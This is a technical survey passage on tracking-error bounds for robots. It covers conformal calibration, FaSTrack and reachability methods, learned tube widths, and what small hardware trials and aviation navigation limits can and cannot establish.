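With α = 0.95, a tube that is 1 cm too narrow incurs 19 times the loss of one that is 1 cm too wide. Widening the tube slightly lowers the loss at rate α when the error lies outside the tube and raises it at rate 1 − α when the error lies inside. The two effects balance when α · P(y > r) = (1 − α) · P(y ≤ r), or P(y ≤ r) = α. The best width is therefore the α quantile of the error, the width that contains the error with probability α.

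This result holds for a network that minimises the expected loss. In practice, a network is trained to minimise the average loss over a finite data set, and training may not reach the minimum, so 95% coverage is the target but isn't guaranteed. For a simulated robot with linear equations, Fan and colleagues compare the learned 95% widths with widths calculated from the equations. The learned widths are slightly smaller, which they attribute to training data that rarely contain the worst sequences of noise. But a correct 95% tube should be smaller than the calculated one, because the calculation assumes that the noise pushes in the worst direction, at its own 95% limit, at every step. That happens far less often than once in twenty runs.

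Tubes can also be narrower if centred on where the robot will probably be. For the doorway robot with u = −2e, 0.25 m of the 0.3 m bound is lag predictable from the plan, so a tube centred on the predicted position needs a half-width of only 0.05 m. A variant of Fan and colleagues' method trains a second network to predict this average error, and the tubes fit the simulated runs more closely. The planner then has to keep the predicted position clear of obstacles, though the plan itself may pass through one.

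The method also widens the tube for unfamiliar inputs. The network has an extra output that is close to zero on the training data and grows as inputs get farther from that data. The tube widens as this output grows, up to a fixed maximum. This helped most when there were few training runs. Fan and colleagues set the strength of the widening and the maximum by hand, and their guarantees assume that the extra output measures unfamiliarity correctly.

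Conformal prediction can turn a learned tube width into a probabilistic guarantee. The engineer makes 199 new runs and records the largest ratio of measured error to predicted width in each. If the 190th smallest ratio is 1.2, a tube 20% wider than predicted contains all of another new run with probability at least 95%.

### One step or the whole run

Fan and colleagues' guarantee applies to each time step separately, but a collision at any step is enough for a run to fail. Suppose a tube contains the error with 90% probability at each of 50 steps. If the steps are independent, about 0.5% of runs (0.9⁵⁰) stay inside the tube throughout. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the same runs leave the tube at every step, and 90% stay inside throughout.

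Tracking errors usually persist for several steps, so the true figure tends to lie between these two. The result can also be worse than under independence. If ten of the steps each fail in a different tenth of the runs, no run stays within the bound throughout. A 90% guarantee per step therefore guarantees nothing about a whole run of ten or more steps.

A union bound covers a whole run by dividing the permitted failure rate among the steps. For 90% coverage over 50 steps, each step may fail in only 0.2% of runs, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. The alternative is to score each run by its largest error, as in the 199-run example. Nine calibration runs are then enough for a 90% bound, regardless of how the steps are correlated.

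If the score is the largest error in a run, the tube has the same width at every step. The width can vary if the engineer multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the largest, choosing the weights that give the smallest threshold. The weights must be chosen on separate runs from those used to set the threshold. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 of its 1,000 calibration runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the threshold. In most of its tests, the weighted score did at least as well as the union bound, but the union bound did better for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions.

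### What 1,000 clean runs establish

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, claim 99.9% for a learned controller after 1,000 simulated runs. They start with a planned path for a car and work backwards from the target region, computing a backward reachable set for each time step. This set contains states from which some permitted command leads into the next set for any disturbance within its limits. A network then learns, step by step, to steer the car towards the centre of the next set.

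The calculation proves that a suitable command exists for every state in these sets, but not that the network finds it. Xu and colleagues state that the trained controller has no formal guarantee of its own, so they test it in 1,000 simulated runs for each of three planned paths, with random starting states and disturbances. A run's score adds up how far the car strays outside a chain of obstacle-free boxes, plus its final distance from the target. A score of zero means the car reached the target safely.

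All 3,000 scores were zero. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives k = ⌈0.999 × 1,001⌉ = 1,000, so the threshold is the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that any future run is certified safe at 99.9% confidence.

The conformal theorem gives a weaker guarantee than this. Before anyone makes the runs, a new run has at least a 99.9% probability of scoring no worse than the worst of 1,000 calibration runs. This probability applies to a whole run along one fixed plan and is an average over all possible sets of calibration runs. Some of those sets would contain failures. The threshold, which is the worst calibration score, would then be above zero, so a new run could meet it and still be unsafe.

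A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs has about a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If it does, its next run still has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, five times the claimed rate. The theorem remains true because in nearly all 1,000-run tests of this controller, at least one run fails and the threshold is above zero.

A user is more likely to want to know how often this particular controller could fail, which can be bounded using the binomial distribution. If its failure rate is p, it completes 1,000 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 0.1% when p is about 0.7%. The 1,000 runs without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is at most 0.7% at 99.9% confidence, or at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 99.9% confidence, Xu and colleagues would need 6,905 runs without a failure. Each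 simulated run took less than 0.03 seconds, so these would take about three minutes.

Both calculations apply only to conditions like those in the simulation, where the disturbance is an independent random draw at every step. The chance that 20 draws in a row push the car the same way along one axis is about one in 500,000, but a steady crosswind would do this in every run. Xu and colleagues also enlarged the starting region by 10%, 20% and 30% and ran 1,000 new simulations for each size, again without a failure. This is the right procedure because the earlier runs give little evidence about starting states outside the original region. Two of the three starting points printed in the paper seem to be misprints, because one lies inside an obstacle and the other lies outside the permitted area.

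### A network in place of the value function

FaSTrack also uses sampling when the grid becomes too large. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table of values with a network that approximates the value function V. The network is trained on sampled relative states and times, and penalised where its output violates the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality or differs from the error function at the start of the calculation. Training took about ten and a half hours for a four-state car and 14 hours for a ten-state quadrotor.

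The network also takes the planner's speed limit as an input, so one network gives a bound for each limit. The planner can then move fast in open space, where a wide tube does no harm, and slow down near obstacles to shrink the tube. In 20 simulated runs with the car, this method reached the goal in an average of 22.5 seconds, compared with 37.3 seconds for the original FaSTrack, and neither collided. A method that plans by random sampling, without a safety guarantee, took 10.9 seconds but collided in 35% of its runs.

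FaSTrack's proof applies to the exact value function, so the approximation needs to be checked separately. For the car, Jeong and colleagues compare the network's bounds with those from a grid and find that the network's are larger. This is encouraging, but larger bounds don't guarantee that the tracking error stays inside them. The tracking controller uses the slope of the value function V, which can be wrong even where V is nearly right. If a small error in V reverses the sign of its slope with respect to speed, the car accelerates when it should brake.

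The 20 collision-free runs add little evidence of safety, because a controller that collides in 14% of runs would still complete 20 runs without a collision 5% of the time. Jeong and colleagues leave formal probabilistic guarantees to future work.

The bound could also fail when the planner slows down. The program first checks that the car's error fits inside the smaller bound. The paper defines this bound as a set of position errors alone, so a car moving too fast could pass the check and then leave the bound.

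An engineer could test the learned bound by starting many runs inside it and counting how often the error leaves the bound. This would give a statistical guarantee for the plans and winds in the test, whereas the exact game covers every permitted plan. Using the learned V to generate adversarial plans would make the test harder, but a flawed V may also miss the most dangerous ones.

### Staying near the data

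If the machine's equations are unknown, engineers can learn a model of its motion from data. The model is usually most accurate near the data, so a bound should be wider elsewhere. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, use a Lipschitz constant L to limit how quickly the model's error can grow with distance. If eᵢ is the error at data point i, then

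model error ≤ the smallest value, over all i, of (L × distance to point i + eᵢ).

Distance here covers both the state and the motor command. The formula applies only within a trusted domain, which contains all states and commands within a distance r of some data point. The planner must keep the whole tube inside this domain.

The model error then acts as a disturbance in a contraction tube, with one complication. A machine that strays from its plan may also stray from the data, where the model is worse. Suppose the doorway robot uses u = v − 2e in still air, its model is wrong by 0.02 m/s at the data points, and L is 0.5 m/s per metre. If the plan stays within 0.1 m of the data and commands play no part, the half-width h satisfies

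2h = 0.5(0.1 + h) + 0.02,

which gives 0.047 m. If the plan strays 1 m from the data, h rises to 0.35 m. With L at 2 or more, the model error would grow at least as fast as the controller's correction, and no constant half-width would exist.

Chou and colleagues report a controller convergence rate of 0.09 per second for their simulated quadrotor, but the growing model error subtracts about 0.15 from it. The bound therefore keeps widening along the plan, though it stays finite for a plan of finite length.

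Chou and colleagues estimate L by sampling. They draw batches of pairs of points from the trusted domain, record the steepest change in model error in each batch, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The fitted upper limit, plus a margin, should be at least as large as the true L with a probability of 97.5%. They estimate the other constants the same way and multiply the probabilities, which gives about 88% for the quadrotor's five constants. This figure depends on the maxima following the fitted distribution, which they check with a goodness-of-fit test.

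This 88% is the probability that all the constants are safe estimates, not the probability that the bound holds on a given run. If they are all safe, the bound holds for every plan whose tube stays inside the trusted domain. If not, the bound may fail repeatedly.

Chou and colleagues test the method in simulation on a car, a quadrotor and a rope with 22 states. They compare their distance-based bound with bounds that assume the same model error everywhere, and also let some planners leave the trusted domain. The table gives the number of trials in which the real error exceeded the bound.

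| Model error assumed in the bound | Must the planner stay in the trusted domain? | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65 trials) | Rope (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from the data | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grows with distance from the data | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |
| Largest error in the training data | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 trials | No plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest error in the training data | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
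| Average error in the training data | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The first two rows use the same formula and differ only in where the planner may go. The formula fails outside the domain because the estimate of L comes from samples inside it. The results inside the domain are good, but ten rope trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Planning was also slow, averaging one minute for the quadrotor and nine for the rope.

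### From one-step errors to safe runs

Ma and colleagues apply conformal prediction to learned controllers that choose actions directly from the machine's state, without a separate plan. They use a learned model to predict the state at each future step, and calibration runs to estimate how far the real state may be from the prediction. If no unsafe state lies within this distance of any predicted state, the starting state passes the safety check. The predicted state replaces the planned state, and the region around it works like a tube.

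They ask for 90% coverage of whole runs and then check 2,000 new starting states. If a fraction s of them passes, the theorem in the paper gives

probability of a safe run ≥ (s − √(ln(2/ε)/(2N))) (1 − δ)(1 − ε),

where N is 2,000, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05. The square root allows for having checked only a sample of starting states. It comes to 0.03, so even if every state passes, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only about 83%.

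The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees only 90% on average over starting states. A controller could meet that average by always staying within the bound from nine tenths of the states and always exceeding it from the rest. Subtracting δ instead of multiplying by 1 − δ removes the need for the stronger assumption. If 97% of starting states pass, at least 97 − 10 = 87% of runs both start from a passing state and stay within the bound. Multiplying gives 87.3%, so the difference is small here, but it grows as fewer states pass.

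On the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole, Ma and colleagues obtain a high guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps. No controller from earlier methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some earlier controllers did almost as well on the drones, but only because they had learned to hover in place instead of doing the task. Ma and colleagues' controllers also rarely broke safety limits in much longer runs. The rate of violations measures safety rather than coverage, since a machine can leave its predicted range without hitting anything.

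*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots that see only camera images. It uses a latent world model, in which one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how a command will change that state. The tracking error is the difference between two latent states and has no physical unit such as metres. A separate network classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe, and conformal prediction sets the threshold using images of known unsafe states.

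To bound the prediction error, another network estimates an ellipsoid around each predicted latent state. This network may get the size wrong, so a held-out set of transitions determines how much to scale all the ellipsoids. Nath and colleagues allow each step a failure probability of δ/T to keep the total over T steps to at most δ. For 90% coverage over 20 steps, each step may fail with a probability of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions. A planner then combines the one-step errors into a tube, taking into account how its feedback will correct them.

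The guarantee covers whole runs, but Nath and colleagues state that it assumes prediction errors while the planner is in control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. To make this more plausible, they collect calibration data from runs with varied starting states and goals. They also keep the whole tube inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states.

### Plans unlike the calibration runs

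A planner can break exchangeability even if the machine and the weather stay the same. It searches for a quick route through the obstacles, and such routes tend to have higher speeds and sharper turns than random ones.

The doorway robot with u = −2e shows how a calibrated bound can fail when the planner's choices differ from the calibration runs. In still air, the robot's lag in metres settles at half the planned speed in m/s. Suppose the engineers calibrate on long, straight plans with speeds spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 m/s. The lag stays below 0.2375 m in 95% of these runs, so a large calibration set gives a bound close to that. A planner that minimizes travel time always chooses 0.5 m/s. The lag then passes 0.2375 m after about 1.5 seconds, so coverage falls from 95% to zero for longer runs. The lag exceeds the bound by only about 1 cm because the planner has a speed limit, but a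 learned model may have no such limit on its errors.

If the tube's width depends on the plan, the planner can also exploit errors in the predicted width. Suppose the predicted tube is too narrow for 5% of plans, and the planner compares 100 independent candidates. The chance that at least one candidate has a tube that is too narrow is 99.4%. The planner will tend to choose such a candidate because narrow tubes fit through tighter gaps and allow shorter routes.

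Chou and colleagues write that a planner "can and will exploit errors in the learned dynamics". In one of their rope trials, a planner that was allowed to leave the trusted domain planned a highly unrealistic motion, and the simulated rope became unstable as soon as the controller tried to follow it. The trials do not show how much optimisation contributes to this problem, because their planner grows a tree of random motions and stops when it reaches the goal. A planner that searched for the quickest route might do worse.

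Confining the planner to familiar states is the reply with the most direct evidence, which comes from the difference between the first two rows of the table. How well it works depends on the type of guarantee. The bound of Chou and colleagues covers every plan in the trusted domain, provided the estimated constants are safe, so the planner cannot find a plan there that violates it. A conformal bound holds on average over the calibration data. The in-domain ellipsoid of Nath and colleagues keeps the planner away from unfamiliar states, but inside it the planner could still favour states where the model is less accurate than average.

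Engineers can also calibrate the bound on the planner's own plans. Ma and colleagues do something similar during training, collecting new data with the latest controller in every round. This calibration is circular because a new bound changes which plans the planner chooses, and those plans may have different errors. Repeating it may help, but the process is not guaranteed to converge.

Engineers can break this circle by freezing the planner, controller and bound together, then testing the complete system on new random tasks. If all 299 runs stay inside the tube, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs on such tasks will leave it. This holds even if the planner exploits the bound, since the test runs include that effect. If the engineers change the bound after seeing the results, they need new runs. The result also covers only tasks like those in the test. A warehouse robot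 tested in wide aisles, for example, could produce very different plans in narrow ones.

For a small library of fixed plans, the engineers can calibrate each plan separately, but they have to allow for the planner favouring plans whose tubes came out too narrow by chance. Splitting a total failure probability of 5% evenly across 100 plans leaves 0.05% for each, which requires at least 1,999 runs per plan, or 199,900 in all. These runs would take about an hour and a half at the speed of Xu and colleagues' car simulation, or about 139 days on a real robot that needed one minute per run.

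## What trials on real machines show

Hardware trials tend to be small because a real robot has to run in real time, while a computer can simulate thousands of runs in a few minutes. Even a small trial can check whether the machine behaves like its tracking model, which proofs and simulations assume. A single run proves the bound wrong for that machine if the tracking error exceeds it while the plan, the wind and the starting error are all within their assumed limits. A few runs may be enough to find a violation, because a fault in the model often has the same effect every time. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the modelled ones, the robot will fall behind on every fast turn.

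Rare errors are much harder to find. After thirty runs without an exceedance, the true exceedance rate could still be almost one in ten at 95% confidence. No number of such runs can establish the worst case, because the hardest combination of plan and wind may never have occurred. Engineers also have to record the tracking error itself, not just count collisions.

### A hopping robot whose tube changes width

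*Dynamic Tube MPC* (Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) tests a learned tube on ARCHER, a robot that hops on a spring-loaded foot and controls its tilt with three flywheels. Its tracking model has 16 states: three for position, four for orientation, and three each for velocity, rotation rate and flywheel speed. The planning model is a point on the floor whose velocity the planner sets directly.

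The tracking controller is a short hand-written rule that computes a desired lean from the position error, the robot's velocity and the planned velocity. It caps the lean because the robot would fall if it leaned too far. The neural network in this system only predicts how wide the tube around the plan has to be.

To train the network, Compton and colleagues simulated 8,192 copies of the robot in parallel, following random plans. They collected 409,600 runs of 20 seconds each, about 95 days of hopping. The real robot's tracking is very sensitive to the position of its centre of mass, so the simulation varied this position within 5 mm, along with stiffness, damping and inertia. This variation makes the tubes wider, which helps them contain the real robot's tracking error.

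Training uses the check loss to produce a tube that contains the error 90% of the time. The paper's formula swaps the two weights, so as printed it would produce a tube that contains the error only 10% of the time. On simulated runs held back from training, the tubes contained the error at least 90% of the time, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the program.

#### Why recent errors help

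Fan and colleagues had already trained a network to predict a tube's width from the plan. Compton and colleagues also give their network the robot's recent tracking errors. Unlike a single measurement, a series of errors can distinguish a robot that is 10 cm from its plan and catching up from one that is 10 cm away and falling further behind. The series carries information about the robot's velocity and lean that the planning model leaves out.

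Networks that received between 1 and 50 past errors, at intervals of 0.1 seconds, all reached 90% coverage, so they were compared on how much wider the tube was than it needed to be. The average excess width shrank as the history grew, but changed little beyond about 25 errors, or 2.5 seconds. On a plan that traced part of a square, the networks with short histories mostly predicted tubes that were too wide, but in one case the tube was too narrow, so a longer history can improve safety as well as save space.

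#### Fixed and changing tubes in a narrow gap

In another test, the robot had to pass through a narrow gap. Compton and colleagues first gave the planner a fixed tube, wide enough to contain 90% of the errors in simulated runs with planned speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The planner could not reach the goal. Lowering the speed limit to 0.04 m/s made the fixed tube narrow enough for the robot to get through, but the trip took about 40 seconds. With the learned tube, the planner moved quickly in the open, slowed down between the obstacles and finished in about 20 seconds.

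All three tubes are designed for 90% coverage. Compton and colleagues chose this level for the fixed tubes because a true invariant set would be hard to compute for this robot, and because matching the learned tube's coverage makes the comparison fairer. The test therefore shows the benefit of letting the width depend on the plan, but it does not compare the learned tube with a proven bound, which would also have to cover the worst 10% of errors.

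#### On the real robot

To run ten times a second on the real robot, the planner stops each optimisation after four iterations, except the first, which runs to the end. Compton and colleagues report several successful trials and plot two of them. In one, the robot heads straight for a tight gap at full speed, slows almost to a standstill between the obstacles and speeds up again on the other side. In the other, it moves through a more cluttered space and slows down in the narrow corridors.

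The reported results do not include the largest tracking error or how often the robot left its tube, so the coverage on the real robot is unknown. Even if the 90% coverage carried over exactly, the robot would spend about two seconds of a 20-second run outside its tube. Most of these departures might be small or happen far from any obstacle. But a run without a collision is weak evidence that the tube was correct, since the design allows the robot to leave it regularly.

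Compton and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it trains on random plans, whereas the planner on the robot optimises its plans. They shaped the random plans to resemble optimised ones, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

### Quadrotor flights inside a precomputed bound

Testing a FaSTrack bound is more direct, because the bound is supposed to hold at every instant. In *Planning, Fast and Slow*, Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017) flew a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, with several planners, each with a different speed limit and its own precomputed bound. The program tried the fastest planner first and switched to a slower one where the faster planner's wider bound would touch an obstacle.

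Slowing down helps a great deal in their model. Along one horizontal axis, let b be the planner's top speed and a the quadrotor's greatest acceleration, and suppose there is no wind. If the plan suddenly reverses while the quadrotor is moving with it at speed b, the quadrotor needs 2b/a seconds to match the new velocity. In that time the plan moves 2b²/a metres relative to the quadrotor. At best, the quadrotor trails the plan by half this distance before the reversal and by the other half afterwards, so

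bound = b²/a.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues limit the tilt to 0.15 radians, which limits acceleration to about 1.5 m/s². The tracking-error bound is then 0.17 m at a planned speed of 0.5 m/s and 0.04 m at 0.25 m/s.

The tracking error has to be inside the slower planner's smaller bound before the system switches to that planner. Some machines have to increase their error before they can reduce it. For example, a car circling a point as tightly as it can has to swing wide before it can get closer. Engineers therefore have to compute a separate bound for the transition. The quadrotor model needs no extra margin, because its error during the transition stays inside the larger of the two planners' bounds.

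During the flights, infrared cameras measured the quadrotor's position and orientation about 235 times a second, and a computer sent it commands by radio 100 times a second. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues plot the position during one flight and write that the quadrotor stayed "well within" the bound, even when the bound changed size. Herbert and colleagues, describing the same work, add that the planner changed about 4.5 seconds after the start. Neither group reports the number of flights or the largest error in metres, so it is unclear how close the quadrotor came to the bound.

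The flight is still a useful test of the six-state model, which assumes that the quadrotor can tilt instantly. This assumption can change the bound a lot. With the tilt, speed and wind limits of Chen and colleagues' ten-state quadrotor, the six-state calculation would give a bound of about 0.10 m, while their model, which includes the time needed to tilt, gives about 0.55 m. A real quadrotor that tilted too slowly could leave the six-state bound at a sharp turn, but the Crazyflie did not in the plotted flight.

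However, an ordinary flight around obstacles may never come close to the worst case. A harder trial would make the plan reverse direction at full speed as soon as the quadrotor had settled behind it, because this manoeuvre determines the bound. Solving the pursuit game produces the worst plan along with the controller, so engineers could fly that plan in an empty room.

The flights also took place under favourable conditions, with external cameras tracking the quadrotor. *What is FaSTrack?*, a project page about the method, describes plans for outdoor flights with a larger drone and onboard sensing. It lists how to update the bound when the structure of the tracking model is wrong as an open question.

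### Ground robots with a measured allowance

In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) divide the tracking error into a part they estimate in simulation and a part they measure on the robot. Their planner chooses from a family of short plans, each described by a few numbers (a speed and a turn rate for a two-wheeled Segway robot). Each new plan starts from the robot's predicted position, so the error resets to zero about twice a second.

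For each coordinate i, the method needs a function gᵢ that limits how quickly the robot and the plan can drift apart:

error in coordinate i at time t ≤ the integral of gᵢ from 0 to t.

A sum-of-squares program treats the robot's drift from its plan as a disturbance and computes a set that contains every position the robot can reach while following any plan in the family. While the robot moves, the planner discards every plan whose part of this set touches an obstacle.

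The proof that this set is large enough relies on an error function, g, that is fitted to samples. Kousik and colleagues simulate the tracking model from many starting states and fit polynomials that lie above all the resulting errors. They use motion-capture recordings of the real robots to set the models' parameters, but the error functions come from simulation. If the samples miss the worst starting state, g may be too small, and so may the proven set.

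A second allowance covers the difference between the tracking model and the real robot. Kousik and colleagues found that the Segway's position estimate was never off by more than 0.1 m while it followed its plans, so they enlarged each obstacle by a further 0.1 m in both directions. They used the same figure for the Rover, a small car-like robot.

An allowance equal to the largest observed error does not cover a larger one, and Kousik and colleagues do not say how many runs the 0.1 m is based on. A designer who doubted that figure could choose a larger allowance, but this would reduce the free space somewhat.

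#### Twenty-six runs without a crash

The Segway drove at up to 1.25 m/s on a 4 by 8 m floor, among randomly placed boxes that it had to detect for itself. Its tracking error grows with its speed, so Kousik and colleagues computed one reachable set for low speeds and another for high speeds. A few times, the gap ahead was too narrow for the high-speed set, so the robot braked to a stop, switched to the low-speed set and drove through.

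The Rover drove along a 7 m mock road at 1 to 1.5 m/s, with one to three boxes in its way. Kousik and colleagues filmed eight runs in a single take and did 18 more. The Rover did not crash in any of the 26 runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to 11%.

Their simulations show how easily a trial of this size can miss a problem. They gave a conventional planner, which builds paths from random branches, different safety margins around the Segway and simulated 1,000 runs with each. The last column of the table gives the chance that 26 runs would include no crash.

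| Margin beyond the robot's radius | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that crashed | Chance of 26 runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 83.6% | 3.6% | 39% |
| 7 cm | 86.2% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 12 cm | 81.9% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 27 cm | 71.9% | 0% | – |

Some of these crashes happened because the planner found no new path in time and the robot could not brake safely, so the margin did not cause all of them. With Kousik and colleagues' own method, the simulated Segway reached the goal in 96.3% of 1,000 runs and never crashed, even with less planning time and a shorter sensing range. But the simulated robot follows the tracking model exactly, so there is no model error for the 0.1 m allowance to cover.

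The hardware trials test this allowance only indirectly. Kousik and colleagues report crashes but not the distance between the robot and its plan, so a reader cannot tell whether the robots ever left their reachable sets.

*Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) combines simulation and measurement in a similar way for a slow robot that moves at no more than 0.1 m/s. The tracking errors come from a simulator. Measurements showed that the real robot's position differed from the simulated one by less than 5 mm, so the planner added 5 mm to the simulated errors in each direction. From 17 different starting positions, the robot passed through a gap less than twice its diameter and reached its goal without touching the obstacles. This is a demanding test of accuracy, because a large error would have caused a collision. It is weaker evidence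 about rare failures than the Rover's, since 17 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%.

### Learned controllers in flight and on the ground

Recent work has tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error in simulation, on many kinds of real robots. The published figures often give the tracking error measured in those tests, not a bound on it. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single learned controller that flies ten different real quadrotors, and reports its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance from the path. It also cites a controller trained specifically for the Crazyflie quadrotor, which had an error of 0.17 m on a figure-eight lasting 5.5 seconds. The general controller's error was slightly larger.

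Root-mean-square error is useful for comparing controllers, but it is a poor guide to how much space a robot needs. A quadrotor that is 0.1 m from its path for 95% of a flight and 0.6 m from it for the rest has a root-mean-square error of about 0.17 m. In a 5.5-second flight, the 0.6 m error would last about a quarter of a second, which is long enough for the quadrotor to hit a wall.

*Chasing Stability* (2025) reports maximum tracking error, not an average. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot running outdoors with a learned controller stayed within 0.25 m of its line to either side and within 0.2 radians of its planned heading. These limits apply only "after the transient", once the robot had settled after starting, so a planner that used 0.25 m as its margin could not rely on that margin during the start. The figure also leaves out error along the direction of travel, where the robot was following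 a speed rather than a position.

#### Speed limits on a racing robot

The most informative of these trials varies the planned speed. In *RACER*, Liu, Eisman and colleagues (2026) race a Go2-W, a four-legged robot with a wheel on each leg. A learned controller moves the 12 leg joints and four wheels to follow a commanded speed and turn rate. The first of two planners assumes that the robot responds to these commands as a simple three-state vehicle would. The second adds a network that predicts how the real motion will differ. Liu and colleagues trained this network on ten million simulated steps, then adjusted it with about 400 steps from the real robot.

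The trials consisted of three runs of three laps with each planner at each speed limit. The table gives the average over the three runs and, for the largest deviation, also the standard deviation.

| Speed limit | Planner | Clean laps out of 3 | Largest deviation from the racing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Simple model | 2.3 | 0.59 ± 0.12 m |
| 1.5 m/s | With learned correction | 3 | 0.42 ± 0.13 m |
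| 2.0 m/s | Simple model | 0 | 0.83 ± 0.57 m |
| 2.0 m/s | With learned correction | 3 | 0.45 ± 0.08 m |
| 3.2 m/s | Simple model | 0 | 0.80 ± 0.22 m |
| 3.2 m/s | With learned correction | 3 | 0.35 ± 0.03 m |

The deviations are measured from a fixed racing line, so they include both tracking error and any gap between the planned path and that line. At the lowest speed limit, the robot also drove more slowly with the corrected planner, averaging 1.21 m/s instead of 1.49 m/s, which may explain part of that planner's advantage there.

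With the simple planner, a margin set from tests at 1.5 m/s would have been too small at 2.0 m/s. The average largest deviation plus two standard deviations was 0.83 m at 1.5 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s the average alone was 0.83 m. In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that the learned controller follows simple commands accurately at low speed but makes much larger errors in fast corners, and that these errors do not grow in proportion to speed. Engineers therefore cannot safely extrapolate from slow trials.

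The learned correction made the robot far more predictable, but it predicts only the likely motion and gives no upper limit on the remaining error. Three runs are also too few to establish a limit. Even under identical conditions, a fourth run would have a one in four chance of deviating more than any of the first three.

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, set a limit in advance on the disturbance acting on a real quadruped, but not on its tracking error. They use this limit to compute the states from which the robot can reach its goal and avoid unsafe states under any disturbance within that limit. A successful trial shows that the robot arrived safely, but engineers would also have to measure the disturbance during the run to find out whether the assumed limit was right.

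### Error limits in everyday aviation

Aircraft follow planned paths under stated error limits every day. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, describes these limits in its *Performance-based Navigation Manual*. Under the RNP 1 (required navigation performance) rule, an aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) either side of its intended path for at least 95% of the flight time. On a two-hour flight, it could spend up to six minutes outside this limit and still comply.

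The manual divides the total error into three parts. Path definition error is the difference between the intended path and the path stored in the aircraft's computer. Navigation system error is the difference between the aircraft's true position and its estimated position. Flight technical error is the distance between the estimated position and the stored path, and it measures how well the pilot or autopilot is following the commands. It is the closest equivalent to a robot's tracking error, though it includes only sideways distance and not delays.

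The division matters because an aircraft's instruments directly show its flight technical error but not its navigation error. An aircraft that appears to be exactly on its path may be far from it if the position estimate is wrong. Kousik and colleagues allow 0.1 m for the same kind of error in their robots' position estimates.

RNP also requires the aircraft to monitor its performance. The system, or the system and the pilot together, must raise an alert if the aircraft no longer meets the 95% requirement, or if the probability of a total sideways error greater than twice the limit rises above 1 in 100,000. For RNP 1, twice the limit is 2 nautical miles.

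Test flights alone could hardly confirm such a small probability. Confirming it at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials with no exceedance. An aircraft therefore estimates its navigation error throughout the flight, using the quality of the signals it receives, and warns the crew when they can no longer rely on the limit.

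## What happens when the real error exceeds the bound

A proven tracking-error bound can be exceeded only if one of its assumptions fails. A statistical bound allows the error to exceed it in a stated share of cases, even when conditions have not changed. With either kind, the planner leaves only as much free space as the bound requires, so a robot that exceeds the bound may hit an obstacle that the plan avoids.

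### Causes

The doorway robot stays within 0.3 m of its plan as long as every assumption holds. The table shows how far it can stray when only one fails.

| Failed assumption | Example | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance stays in the disturbance set | The wind blows at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s | 0.45 m |
| The tracking model is correct | The robot moves at only 80% of the commanded velocity | 0.375 m |
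| The motors have their full strength | The top speed drops from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s | Grows by up to 0.1 m every second |
| The robot knows its position | The position estimate is off by 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| The controller keeps adjusting its command | The computer freezes for 0.8 seconds and the last command stays on | 0.66 m |
| The bound is numerically exact | A coarse grid gives a bound of 0.28 m | 0.3 m |
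| Each new plan starts within the bound | A new plan starts 0.5 m from the robot | 0.5 m |

Some of these failures are hard to detect. If the position estimate is wrong, the controller still keeps the estimated error within 0.3 m, so the robot's records don't show that the real error exceeded the bound. A motor that has lost half its top speed behaves normally until the controller commands more than 0.5 m/s, which happens only when the robot is more than 0.25 m from its plan.

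A short freeze does no harm in this example. If the computer freezes when the robot is 0.3 m from the plan, the robot keeps moving at the commanded 0.6 m/s, while the plan and the wind can close the gap at another 0.6 m/s. The robot can then be up to 0.3 m past the planned point after half a second, and up to 0.66 m past it after 0.8 seconds.

### A stronger wind in the doorway

Suppose the wind reaches 0.4 m/s. If the plan moves into the wind at its full speed of 0.5 m/s, the two motions together push the robot and the plan apart at 0.9 m/s, and the controller u = −2e balances this only at an error of 0.45 m. The robot's radius adds 0.15 m, so the robot needs 0.6 m on each side of the plan. The doorway leaves only 0.5 m on each side, so the bound does not rule out the robot hitting the frame.

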